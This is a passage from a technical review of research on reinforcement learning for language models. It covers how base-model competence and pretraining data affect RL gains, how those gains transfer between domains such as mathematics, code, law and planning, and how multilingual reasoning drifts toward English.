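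Before RL, the smallest model tried to work through the averages step by step but rarely got them right. After RL, it mostly gave an answer without calculating. Lu and colleagues suggest that it shifted towards guessing because its calculations failed so often. RL can therefore train a weak model to stop using a sound method that it carries out badly. By contrast, RL made the larger models more likely to average over one or two variables at a time and reduced their reasoning errors.

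RL failed on counterfactual questions at every model size. These questions call for two linked copies of the network, one for what happened and one for the imagined alternative. Lu and colleagues found no model trying this in the solutions they read, before or after RL. Describing the method in the prompt made little difference to accuracy, so failing to think of it was probably not the models' only difficulty.

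Model size affects much more than starting competence, so comparing sizes cannot show that competence alone made the difference. Changing a model's behaviour before RL gives more direct evidence. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) linked success under RL to four behaviours: checking results, backtracking from failed attempts, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. According to Qu's summary, models without these behaviours improved less under the same RL. Continued pretraining on text rich in them enabled a model that had stopped improving to benefit from RL.

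### How much earlier training is enough

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much exposure to a new setting a model needs before RL. They pretrained models on zoo problems of every difficulty and a varying share of two-operation school problems. They then ran RL on equal numbers of zoo and school problems, with up to 20 operations. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, RL did not improve performance on them. At 1%, RL improved performance even on the longest school problems.

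In that experiment, the RL data included school problems, so it tested whether the model could learn them rather than whether skill would transfer from zoo problems. Two other experiments tested transfer by using only zoo problems for RL:

| School problems in pretraining | Effect on school problems of RL on zoo problems only |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of the data, with 2 to 20 operations | Substantial transfer |
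| 1% of the data, all with 2 operations | Minimal transfer |

A small number of school problems of every length prepared the model for transfer better than a ten times larger share of very short ones. The model given the short problems also needed to practise school problems during RL. Once these made up 10% of the RL problems, its pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points.

#### RL during pretraining

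Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked how early a model is ready for RL on ordinary mathematics. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to versions saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. Mathematics made up an unusually large share of the pretraining data, about 20%, so if the data was evenly mixed, this version had already seen some 800 million tokens of mathematics.

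On MATH, the harder benchmark, RL alone was less effective, so Bansal and colleagues tried a larger model and, separately, more pretraining. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, scored higher both before and after RL but gained no more from RL than the smaller model did. Adding 10 billion tokens, mostly of mathematics, to the smaller model's pretraining made its gain from RL much larger.

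The stage before RL also affected success over many attempts. RL applied directly to the pretrained model raised pass@32, whereas RL after SFT on the same problems slightly lowered it. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already supplied the solutions, so RL only refined them. This cannot fully explain the crossing curves reported by Yue and colleagues, because their mathematics runs included purely pretrained models, unless those models' pretraining data had a similar effect to SFT. Those curves also often crossed only after more than 32 attempts.

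#### Mid-training or more RL

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on preparing the model. RL is expensive because the model writes several answers to each problem. In Zhang and colleagues' setting, it wrote six, and they allowed 2,048 tokens for each. They estimate that RL uses 5/3 as much computation per token as mid-training, since it includes writing the answer, comparing it with the base model for the KL penalty and updating the weights. One RL problem therefore costs as much as

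5/3 × 6 × 2,048 = 20,480

tokens of mid-training. They divided equal budgets between the two stages, using mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations in both.

| Goal | Best division of the budget |
|---|---|
| pass@1 on 11 to 14 operations | 80% mid-training, 20% RL |
| pass@1 on 15 to 20 operations | 20% mid-training, 80% RL |
| pass@128 on 15 to 20 operations, budget of 4.2 billion tokens | 20% mid-training, 80% RL |
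| pass@128 on 15 to 20 operations, budget of 8.4 billion tokens or more | RL alone |

Mid-training was thus most useful for reliability on problems close to those in training. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, but the last row shows that RL alone solved the widest range of these problems when the budget was large enough.

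In *MidTool*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied mid-training for software tool use. They mid-trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 20.3 billion tokens of documentation, code and examples of tool use. They then gave these models, and versions without this mid-training, the same SFT followed by RL in 526 synthetic environments. They tested the models on three benchmarks outside those environments: BFCLv3, which checks whether a model calls functions correctly; MCP-Universe, which uses real tool servers; and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. The table gives the change in each score from RL, in points.

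| Test | 4B, no mid-training | 4B, mid-training | 8B, no mid-training | 8B, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3, overall | −0.2 | +3.9 | −1.8 | +4.0 |
| MCP-Universe, score | +1.3 | +5.1 | +0.5 | +7.3 |
| τ²-Bench, pass@1 | +4.5 | +7.7 | +7.2 | +6.6 |

On BFCLv3 and MCP-Universe, RL transferred well only for the mid-trained models. Mid-training was not always necessary, because RL helped on τ²-Bench with or without it. Every model scored zero on the web-search part of MCP-Universe, before and after RL.

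It is less clear which part of the mid-training made the difference. The data included recorded sessions from the same family of synthetic environments that RL used, and examples written by GPT-5 models. Jiang and colleagues compared mixtures of mid-training data only after SFT, so we can't tell from those comparisons what prepared the models for RL.

### Measuring the edge before training

Zhang and colleagues define the "edge of competence" by the base model's pass@128, because defining it as the problems on which RL turns out to work would make the view circular. They advise developers to choose problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves within many, and to test again as the model improves.

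Qu's results allow a rough check of such predictions. The study covered three models with six training histories each, giving 18 starting points. All nine that had solved at least one held-out problem in 64 attempts improved under RL. Of the nine that had solved none, eight did not improve and the ninth, a Gemma model, did. Whether a starting point had solved any held-out problem therefore correctly predicted whether it would improve in 17 of 18 cases.

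Mastery of the separate steps predicted the outcome less well, with 13 correct predictions. It was wrong for the two Qwen models that had learned F and G separately, and for all three models that had learned F and 300 combinations. Those three models scored 0% or 1% on G alone but could sometimes use G within a complete solution, and RL raised their pass@1 to between 17% and 40%. Qu accepts that the experiments do not show that testing separate steps is better than testing complete solutions. Testing the steps may still help a developer choose a remedy after RL has failed.

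Gemma's result also shows how hard it is to locate the limit of what a base model can do. If Gemma solved each of the six training prompts only once, its success rate was 6 in 128,000 attempts, or about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts in the held-out test would produce no correct answers about 64% of the time.

Even an accurate measurement of what the base model can do would not always predict the outcome. When Bansal and colleagues repeated RL on models saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, changing only the random seed, some runs improved and others failed. The figures they report for these early models come from the favourable runs. They also found that models with higher pass@k before RL tended to have higher pass@k afterwards. Pass@k before RL is therefore useful for predicting the final score, but less useful for predicting the gain, as the 4-billion-parameter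 model showed.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, compared possible predictors of the final results of models that go through SFT before RL. According to Qu, a high score after SFT could even accompany a worse final result, while pass@k at large k and prediction error on held-out examples were much better predictors.

The results that this view has most trouble explaining come from Yue and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems, many of which met the definition of the edge, and the model had ample room to improve on held-out problems from the same source. Yet pass@256 on the held-out problems fell during RL. Zhang and colleagues attribute such results to thorough coverage of mathematics in pretraining, but that does not easily explain a decline when the model had so much left to learn. One possible explanation is that the arithmetic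 problems used by Zhang and colleagues all involve the same few operations, so practice on one helps with the rest, whereas competition problems have less in common and learning some may interfere with others.

### From small models to large ones

The most tightly controlled evidence comes from very small models. Zhang and colleagues used models with 100 million parameters, and Qu's had fewer than 2 billion. Lu and colleagues found a similar dependence on starting competence in models of up to 32 billion parameters, but they tested only one kind of task and did not know what the pretraining data contained. Larger models started with higher accuracy in their tests, which suggests that RL can improve performance on more tasks as models grow. However, the failure on counterfactual questions at 32 billion parameters shows that size alone was not enough for every task.

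Specific thresholds are unlikely to carry over to models pretrained on much more data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 1% of pretraining was 100 million tokens. For a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, the same amount would be 0.001% of the data, while 1% would be 100 billion tokens. The experiment kept the total number of pretraining tokens fixed, so it doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters.

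Real tasks also make Qu's second measurement harder. The steps for solving a string problem are known, but two lawyers may reach the same correct answer by different routes. A model could therefore fail a test of one supposed step and still solve the problem another way. Measuring complete solutions avoids this difficulty, as long as someone can reliably tell which answers are correct.

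## Does training on one kind of task improve performance on another?

RL on one kind of task often changes a model's scores on other kinds, but the size and direction of the change vary widely. In published comparisons, the change on untrained subjects ranges from a gain of 46 percentage points to a loss of 28. Scores in mathematics and programming often improve even when a model trains on something else. Scores on logic puzzles, formal planning, and legal or medical questions improve less reliably and sometimes fall.

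If RL mainly re-weights existing abilities, transfer should be largest on tasks the base model can already sometimes do. If RL teaches new skills, transfer should depend on whether two tasks need the same skill. A model may also score better on a new task only because it has learned to put its answer where the checking program looks for it.

### Algorithms, algebra and games

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) describe a library of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. They used GRPO to train the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of problems at a time, then tested it on other categories. The table gives its accuracy before RL (in per cent) and the change after RL (in percentage points). A dash marks a pair with no reported result.

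| Test category | Before RL | RL on algebra | RL on algorithmic tasks | RL on logic | RL on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | +29.1 | – | +21.8 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | +16.6 | +15.6 | – | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | +22.3 | – | +6.0 |
| Algorithmic tasks | 13.5 | +7.2 | – | +2.9 | – |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | +9.1 | +2.7 |
| Cognition (patterns) | 11.6 | – | – | +13.3 | +13.1 |
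| Games | 8.4 | +0.8 | – | −0.8 | – |
| ARC (rules behind grids) | 6.5 | −2.3 | – | – | −2.2 |

These gains are in percentage points, although the paper marks them with a percent sign. For example, algorithmic training raised algebra accuracy from 23.8% to 52.9%.

Transfer was much stronger in some directions than in others. Algorithmic training raised algebra scores by 29.1 points, while algebra training raised algorithmic scores by only 7.2. The model trained on games soon stopped improving at them, yet it gained 21.8 points in algebra. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that a model learns from games how to satisfy constraints, and that this skill also helps in algebra.

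Part of the gain may instead come from better formatting. The reward included 0.2 for correct formatting, which the model learned early in training. The test scores count only correct answers, but a checker can miss a correct answer in the wrong format. Formatting is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because algorithmic training and games training used the same format reward, yet one added 22.3 points in geometry and the other added 6.0.

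Gains were no larger when the training and test tasks came from the same category. After the model trained on several tasks from one category, its accuracy on a new task from that category rose by 11.7 points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithmic tasks, 6.3 in arithmetic, 3.3 in games and 2.0 in cognition. Each test had only 50 problems, so the smallest gains amount to one or two problems per run. The tests also differ from those in the table, so the two sets of gains are not directly comparable.

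The base model again made a large difference. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on the library's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks and tested them on established mathematics benchmarks. On MATH, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%, even though it trained for 800 steps and Qwen for 600. On GSM8K, both gained 0.5 points, which is less than the standard error. The GSM8K prompt contained eight worked examples and the MATH prompt contained none, so Qwen's gain on MATH may partly reflect learning how to present an answer without examples to follow.

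### Six domains and two model sizes

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Their training dataset, Guru, has about 92,000 problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. In simulation problems, the model must predict a program's output, or find an input that would produce a given output, without running the program. To test transfer, they ran GRPO separately on 3,000 problems from each domain, starting from the purely pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B.

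Models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other domains, but improved little at logic, simulation and table tasks unless they trained on the domain being tested. The pattern was very similar at both model sizes. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference between domains to pretraining, in which the model would have seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science. They conclude that RL draws out existing knowledge in those domains and is more likely to teach new skills in the others.

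Task difficulty is another possible explanation. Even within mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores more on easier tests such as MATH500 and HumanEval (short programming exercises) than on AIME24 and LiveCodeBench, which use competition problems. Scores barely improved on the tests where they started lowest, including ARC-AGI and one of the simulation tests. Low pretraining exposure may cause low starting scores, but a task can also be hard for other reasons, and this experiment cannot separate the effect of exposure from that of other sources of difficulty.

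To reduce the risk of mistaking better instruction-following for better reasoning, the study continued each run until accuracy levelled off and used the same system prompt throughout. It also selected the version of each model with the best average across all 13 tests, which favours versions that transfer well.

#### Mixing domains and choosing harder problems

Training on all six sets together matched or beat training on the target domain alone. The mixed run used the same 3,000 problems from the target domain plus 15,000 from the other five, so adding other subjects did little visible harm. A developer who wants a model to improve in several areas can train on all of them instead of relying on transfer.

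Harder training problems had mixed effects. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps on either a full range of mathematics problems or a selection of mostly harder ones:

| Test | Full range | Mostly harder problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.8% | 78.6% | +2.8 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 52.1% | 58.4% | +6.3 |
| AIME24 | 15.8% | 21.7% | +5.9 |
| HumanEval | 82.3% | 73.1% | −9.2 |
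| LiveCodeBench | 11.1% | 10.7% | −0.4 |
| HiTab (tables) | 56.5% | 53.5% | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt (tables) | 32.0% | 35.5% | +3.5 |

Training on harder problems improved mathematics scores but lowered scores on easy programming exercises by nine points. Accuracy on HumanEval dropped sharply after about 100 steps, and accuracy on HiTab after about 150. Problems of the right difficulty for the training subject may therefore be a poor choice for other subjects.

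#### How broad a domain is

Cheng and colleagues also trained models on the full collection and compared them with public models that other teams had trained from the same Qwen2.5 base models. Two of these, Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL, focus on mathematics. The scores for the 7-billion-parameter versions, in per cent, suggest that a label such as "tables" covers quite different skills:

| Test | Guru | Open-Reasoner-Zero | SimpleRL |
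|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra Puzzle (logic) | 39.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| HiTab (tables) | 74.2 | 54.1 | 50.4 |
| FinQA (financial tables) | 34.7 | 37.6 | 35.1 |
| CRUXEval, finding an input (simulation) | 61.7 | 69.4 | 56.3 |

Guru leads by at least 20 points on Zebra puzzles and HiTab, and its training data included questions of both kinds. It has no lead on FinQA, which was not in its training data, although two other collections of table questions were. The 32-billion-parameter models are also within a point of each other on FinQA. Training on tables therefore seems to have improved performance on particular kinds of table question more than on financial tables in general. The models differ in both training data and methods, though, so the comparison is only a rough guide to transfer.

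The Zebra puzzles also bear on whether RL can add abilities. With repeated sampling, both Guru models kept their lead over their base models on these puzzles. On AIME24, the smaller base model caught up at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but the larger one did not. The puzzle results are evidence that RL can extend what a model can do on a task it has practised. They don't show transfer, because the puzzles were part of the training data.

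### Law, medicine and finance

Professional subjects are a harder test because a correct answer often depends on background knowledge and on interpreting a document. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 14 public RL-trained models with their base models on 16 benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks form a "general reasoning" group: LegalBench for law, FinBench for finance, PubMedQA and MedQA for medicine, and TabFact for checking statements against tables.

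On average, accuracy rose by 3.57 points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 1.48 points in other domains. Changes in those other domains ranged from −27.9 to +46.3 points, and without the largest gain the average would be about −5. That gain came from a model trained on mathematics and code, whose base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, specialises in mathematics. The base model may have answered other questions so poorly that any training in giving clear answers would help.

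Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on general reasoning. Models trained only on mathematics gained 4.8 points on code, and those trained only on code gained 15.4 on mathematics. Both groups gained more on the subject they were not trained on than on the one they were.

#### Three runs from one base model

Public models differ in their data, algorithms and settings, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They applied GRPO to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on worked solutions from a larger reasoning model. One run used 40,000 mathematics problems, a second used 40,000 programming problems, and a third used 40,000 questions from other subjects.

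Training on mathematics improved both mathematics and code but lowered general reasoning. Training on code also lowered general reasoning. Training on other subjects was meant to teach general reasoning but significantly lowered it, while significantly improving mathematics and leaving code about the same.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in structure. Mathematics and programming follow definite steps, so skills carry over between them. Questions about law or medicine have less in common with one another, so practice on some may not help with others. Hu and colleagues also propose that less structured reasoning contains the components of structured reasoning, which would explain why general training helped mathematics. Guru suggests a simpler explanation, that this kind of model improves at mathematics after RL on almost anything.

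The general reasoning score weights each benchmark by its number of problems, so a large benchmark counts for much more than a small one. A fall in the score therefore does not mean that performance fell in each of law, medicine and finance.

#### The finance model

The most specific evidence on professional subjects comes from Fino1-8B, a model trained on financial questions. Compared with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its base model, it scored lower on the legal, medical and table tests:

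| Test | Base model | Fino1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 6.42% | 4.84% |
| PubMedQA | 3.26% | 1.28% |
| TabFact | 64.18% | 48.39% |

The legal and medical scores are too low to be good measures of knowledge in those fields. PubMedQA questions have three possible answers (yes, no or maybe), so random guessing would get about a third right. A score of 3.26% suggests that the checker could not find a usable answer in most responses. The fall on TabFact is more informative, although the final score is about what guessing true or false would achieve.

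Fino1 also scored 3.8 points lower on its in-domain tests, so it is an example of a model that got worse generally rather than of financial skill that failed to transfer. The Thai study remains better evidence about law, because its models clearly improved on the kind of question they were trained on, although their results diverged on tax rulings.

### Mathematics as a source and as a target

In a newer comparison, training on mathematics greatly improved performance on general-knowledge questions. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and Text-to-SQL, in which the model turns a question into a database query. The general-knowledge set includes questions on law and medicine.

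In one study, researchers mainly aimed to guarantee a minimum accuracy on unseen problems. They first trained a teacher model with RL, then trained a compact student to match the teacher's word probabilities on the student's own answers. The student's training changed only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. Such a small update leaves little room to memorise the training set, which makes a useful guarantee possible.

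For tests in another domain, the guarantee does not depend on the size of the update. It depends on m, the number of test problems, n, the number of answers to each, and δ, the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong:

guaranteed accuracy = measured accuracy − (1 + √(1/n)) × √(ln(2/δ) / 2m).

Zhu and colleagues used 4,096 problems, 64 answers to each and a δ of 0.05. The amount subtracted is then

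(1 + 1/8) × √(3.69 / 8,192) = 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. The figures they report for transfer between domains are these guaranteed minimums, so the measured accuracies were slightly higher.

Training on mathematics raised guaranteed accuracy above the base model's in all three other domains. The largest gain between any two domains was 25.9 points, from mathematics to general knowledge. General knowledge improved after every kind of training. Text-to-SQL was the most isolated domain, since no model trained elsewhere reached 13% guaranteed accuracy on it.

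Mathematics was the hardest domain to improve by training on other domains, which either had little effect on its score or lowered it. The largest fall was 4.0 points, after Text-to-SQL training, but that figure compares a guaranteed minimum with the base model's score. Adding back the 2.4 points subtracted to get that minimum gives a measured fall of about 1.6. The evidence for a large difference between mathematics as a source and as a target of transfer is therefore stronger than the evidence that Text-to-SQL training harms it.

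Two of these findings conflict with the earlier studies. Hu and colleagues found that mathematics training lowered general reasoning, and Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics readily improved after training on other subjects. Differences in the base models and tests could explain both conflicts. For example, Zhu and colleagues' mathematics problems go up to olympiad level, and in Guru too the harder mathematics tests gained less from other domains. Zhu and colleagues' general-knowledge test also required the final answer in the same kind of box as their mathematics problems. Hu and colleagues' base model had already learned to write out full solutions, so it may have had less to gain from practice presenting answers.

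Response length could also matter. Zhu and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens in both training and testing. A model that learns to finish within the limit on one task may finish more often on every other task, even if its reasoning has not improved.

### Planning in unfamiliar domains

Formal planning lets researchers change the problem while keeping the language and the answer format constant. In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a domain file lists the available actions, the conditions each one requires and its effects. A problem file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. A plan is a list of actions, such as moving a truck from one depot to another, and a program can check whether each action is allowed and whether the plan reaches the goal.

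Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on 40,000 problems from ten planning domains, with plans from a conventional planning program. After three passes through the data with SFT alone, the model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from the same domains. Another version produced valid plans for 51.9% after one pass of SFT, and 78.1% after further RL with GRPO.

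They then tested every version on 500 problems, 250 from each of two domains absent from training, Rover and Briefcase. Neither the SFT version nor the GRPO version solved any of them. If the problems are representative, the success rate is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Each model had only one attempt per problem and nearly always chose the most probable next word, so the test does not show whether repeated sampling would have found some valid plans.

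Some of what the models learned carried over to the new domains. Their plans used correct syntax, gave each action the right kind of objects and seldom broke the conditions for an action. But the plans looped or wandered without approaching the goal. The reward may have encouraged this slightly, since it gave 0.1 to an executable plan that missed the goal and −0.1 to a plan that broke a condition. The reward cannot be the main cause, because the models trained only with SFT behaved the same way.

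Performance on familiar domains also depended heavily on wording and notation. When Belcamino and colleagues replaced meaningful names with arbitrary symbols in both training and testing, the SFT model's success in the Maintenance domain dropped from 98% to 0%. Removing brackets and time stamps from the plans lowered its success in the Blocksworld domain from 90% to 4%. The version trained with GRPO solved 92% of the Blocksworld problems with the same shortened notation. RL therefore overcame a notation problem in a familiar domain but did not help the model plan in a new one.

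The experiment covers one small model, two unseen domains and a single run of each method. Scores in some domains also changed erratically during training. The Blocksworld score, for instance, went from 96% to 50% to 90% over three passes of ordinary SFT. This kind of variation is unlikely to explain complete failure on 500 problems, but training on many more domains might give a different result.

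### Three explanations of the pattern

The results suggest three possible explanations for transfer. Performance on a task may improve because the task was common in pretraining, because its solutions have the same structure as those in training, or because its answers have the same format as those in training. The table shows how well each explanation fits the main results.

| Study | Training and test | Result | Frequency in pretraining | Solution structure | Answer format |
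|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Algorithmic tasks, tested on algebra | +29.1 points | Fits | Fits | Partly fits |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Algorithmic tasks or games, tested on geometry | +22.3 or +6.0 points | Does not explain the difference | Could fit | Does not explain the difference |
| Cheng and colleagues | Other domains, tested on mathematics, code and science | Gains | Fits | Partly fits | Does not fit |
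| Cheng and colleagues | Other domains, tested on logic, simulation and tables | Little gain | Fits | Partly fits | Does not fit |
| Cheng and colleagues | Harder mathematics instead of a full range, tested on HumanEval | 9.2 points lower | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Hu and colleagues | Mathematics or code, tested on general reasoning | Losses | Unclear | Fits | Unclear |
| Zhu and colleagues | Mathematics, tested on general knowledge | +25.9 points (guaranteed minimum) | Unclear | Does not fit | Fits |
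| Zhu and colleagues | Other domains, tested on mathematics | Little change or a loss | Does not fit | Could fit | Does not fit for general knowledge |
| Belcamino and colleagues | Ten planning domains, tested on two others | 0 of 500 solved | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |

#### Frequency in pretraining

How often a domain appears in the pretraining data best explains the division Cheng and colleagues found. This explanation also agrees with experiments by Ni and colleagues, in which small models usually gained nothing on tasks missing from pretraining. For Qwen, however, it depends on an assumption about what the pretraining data contained. The domains assumed to be rare in that data also had some of the hardest tests, so difficulty might predict the results just as well.

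How often a subject appears in pretraining cannot explain why different kinds of training have different effects on that subject. Qwen's pretraining contained the same amount of geometry in both cases, but its geometry score rose 22.3 points after RL on algorithmic tasks and 6.0 points after RL on games. If frequent subjects were easier to improve, mathematics should also have improved easily in the study by Zhu and colleagues. It did not, although their problems may have been too hard for the model to benefit.

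#### Shared solution structure

Shared structure can explain why one kind of training helps more than another. It fits the mutual gains between mathematics and code, and the losses on general reasoning that followed training on either. But Cheng and colleagues found that code training helped little with simulation problems, which require a model to trace a program step by step and so should have much in common with writing one. The planning domains have even more in common with one another, since all require a sequence of permitted actions that leads to a goal.

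The larger weakness is that researchers usually judge how similar two tasks are after seeing the results. Almost any successful transfer can then count as evidence of a shared skill, such as when training on games improves algebra. A fair test would rank pairs of tasks by similarity before training. Yuan and colleagues came closer to this by choosing the shared skill in advance, and found that training on string tasks improved performance on arithmetic puzzles.

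#### Shared answer format

Some of the largest gains plausibly come from learning the answer format, especially for base models that produce correct answers but format them badly. This could explain much of the improvement in general knowledge after training on mathematics. If it explained all of it, training on general knowledge should also have improved mathematics, since both required a boxed answer, but it did not. One possible reason is that the base model already boxed its answers to mathematics problems, so training could not improve its formatting there.

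Guru provides stronger evidence against the idea that answer format decides transfer. Its checkers look for a final answer in a marked place in mathematics, logic, simulation and table tasks, but run the model's program in code tasks. If format decided transfer, mathematics training should have helped logic, simulation and tables more than code, but it did not. The planning results are even clearer evidence, because the models wrote correctly formatted plans for the new domains but solved none of the problems.

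#### Separating the explanations

Each of these explanations may account for part of a gain. A researcher could separate them by recording, before RL, how often the base model's answers fail only because of their format, how often it solves the new task within many attempts, and which skills the two tasks share. Comparing several kinds of training on the same test would then show whether the choice of training task accounts for any of the gain that the first two measurements don't.

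The loss on HumanEval would still need a different explanation. Both runs started from the same model, used mathematics problems for training and were tested on the same programming exercises. Only the difficulty of the training problems differed. The sudden drop after about 100 steps suggests that continued training on hard problems can damage an ability that the model started with or gained earlier in the run. A single test at the end of training would not show when the drop happened.

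## How much pretraining in the target language does a model need?

The amount of pretraining a model needs in a language depends on what it has to do in that language. A model solving a mathematics problem in Thai may only need to read Thai well enough to work the problem out in English. It needs practice to write its reasoning in Thai, and it can answer questions about Thai tax law from memory only if its training data covered that law. Researchers often call all of this the model's language prior, but RL affects each part differently.

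### Four parts of a language prior

The most basic factor is how efficiently the model represents the script. A tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model reads it, and some languages need more tokens than others for the same content. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 models need almost the same number of tokens for Chinese as for English, but 1.314 times as many for Russian. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, a model can therefore fit only as much reasoning in Russian as it could in about 6,200 tokens of English. RL doesn't change the tokenizer, but it can teach a model to write more briefly.

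RL can draw out fluency, the ability to understand and write the language, but is badly suited to creating it. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, while a typical reward is a single number for a whole answer. A reward for good Thai also has no effect until the model writes some good Thai.

A model may be fluent in a language but still unable to reason at length in it. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured Qwen2.5-7B's average loss per token on correct answers in English and Korean, where a higher loss means the model gave the answer a lower probability. On general-knowledge questions, the loss was 1.4 in English and 1.6 in Korean. On GSM8K solutions, it was 1.8 and 4.0. Losses in two languages are not strictly comparable because the tokens differ, but the gap was far wider for mathematical reasoning. RL can strengthen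 reasoning in a language if the model already reaches some correct answers by reasoning in that language.

The last part is knowledge found mainly in texts in the language, such as a country's statutes. If pretraining did not supply this knowledge, RL would have to create it. A reward can confirm a lucky guess about one tax rate, but the model learns no other rate from it. Ni and colleagues' models failed for a similar reason on symbols absent from pretraining. A model needs much less of this knowledge when the prompt includes the statute, as in the Thai training data.

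### Multilingual and mathematical pretraining

Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, tested understanding a language separately from reasoning in it. They trained four pretrained models on the same 20,000 worked solutions in English, using SFT rather than RL. They then gave the models MATH-500 problems in nine other languages and had them reason either in English or in the language of the problem. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

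| Pretrained model | English problems | Nine languages, reasoning in English | Nine languages, reasoning in the same language | Thai, reasoning in Thai | Swahili, reasoning in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.2 | 80.4 | 32.3 | 28.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 92.2 | 81.4 | 12.6 | 11.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 94.6 | 90.4 | 62.0 | 77.4 | 21.2 |
| Gemma3-12B-PT | 76.6 | 74.4 | 39.7 | 34.4 | 40.4 |

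The first two models make the cleanest comparison because Qwen2.5-Math-7B is Qwen2.5-7B after continued pretraining on more than a trillion tokens, mostly of mathematics in English and Chinese. This pretraining slightly improved reasoning in English but badly weakened it in the other languages. Even in Chinese, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 39.8%. More pretraining on a subject can therefore make a model worse at reasoning about it in the user's language.

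Qwen3 and Gemma 3 had broader multilingual pretraining than the Qwen2.5 models and kept more of their English performance when reasoning in other languages. They also differ from those models in architecture and amount of training data, so language coverage may not explain the whole improvement. Stronger evidence for the effect of coverage comes from Swahili, where Gemma 3's reasoning was almost twice as accurate as Qwen3's, despite Gemma 3 scoring 18 points lower in English. General mathematical ability cannot explain that difference.

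The three models in the Thai legal study also derive from Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B solved 87.0% of the Thai problems when it reasoned in English, so it could already read Thai well enough for mathematics. It was weaker when it reasoned in Thai. Legal Thai may be harder to read, but basic comprehension was probably not the main thing the two Thai adaptations added.

Models perform poorly in some languages that pretraining covered thinly partly because they lack practice, and a small amount of SFT in the language can help a lot. In experiments by Barua and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base trained on 1,000 translated solutions in the target language outperformed the version trained on 20,000 English ones in several weaker languages. On MMLU-ProX, a test of general reasoning and knowledge, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 34.0% in Telugu and from 31.5% to 40.0% in Marathi. In French and Thai, it was lower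 than with the English data.

### Drift towards the dominant language

RL can widen the gap between a model's ability to read a language and its ability to reason in it. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), first released as *Cross-lingual Collapse*, describes GRPO training on GSM8K problems translated into five languages. The reward depended on correctness, not on the language of the reasoning. Before RL, at least three-quarters of the words in each model's reasoning were in the language of the problem. Each cell below gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the share of words in the problem's language after RL.

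| Language | OLMo-2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +34.3; 0.3% | +7.4; 94.1% | +1.3; 92.9% |
| Japanese | +45.4; 2.3% | +6.6; 96.4% | +7.5; 95.8% |
| Korean | +39.9; 14.3% | +14.5; 82.4% | +3.5; 94.3% |
| Thai | +27.2; 1.4% | +16.3; 84.1% | +31.7; 8.3% |
| Ukrainian | +37.8; 0.3% | +17.1; 0.3% | +4.9; 99.3% |

OLMo, whose pretraining data was mostly English, switched to English for every language. Llama and Qwen did not switch for Chinese or Japanese, which have plentiful pretraining text. Among the languages with less text, Llama switched for Ukrainian but not Thai, while Qwen did the opposite. How much text is available in a language is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular model will switch to English.

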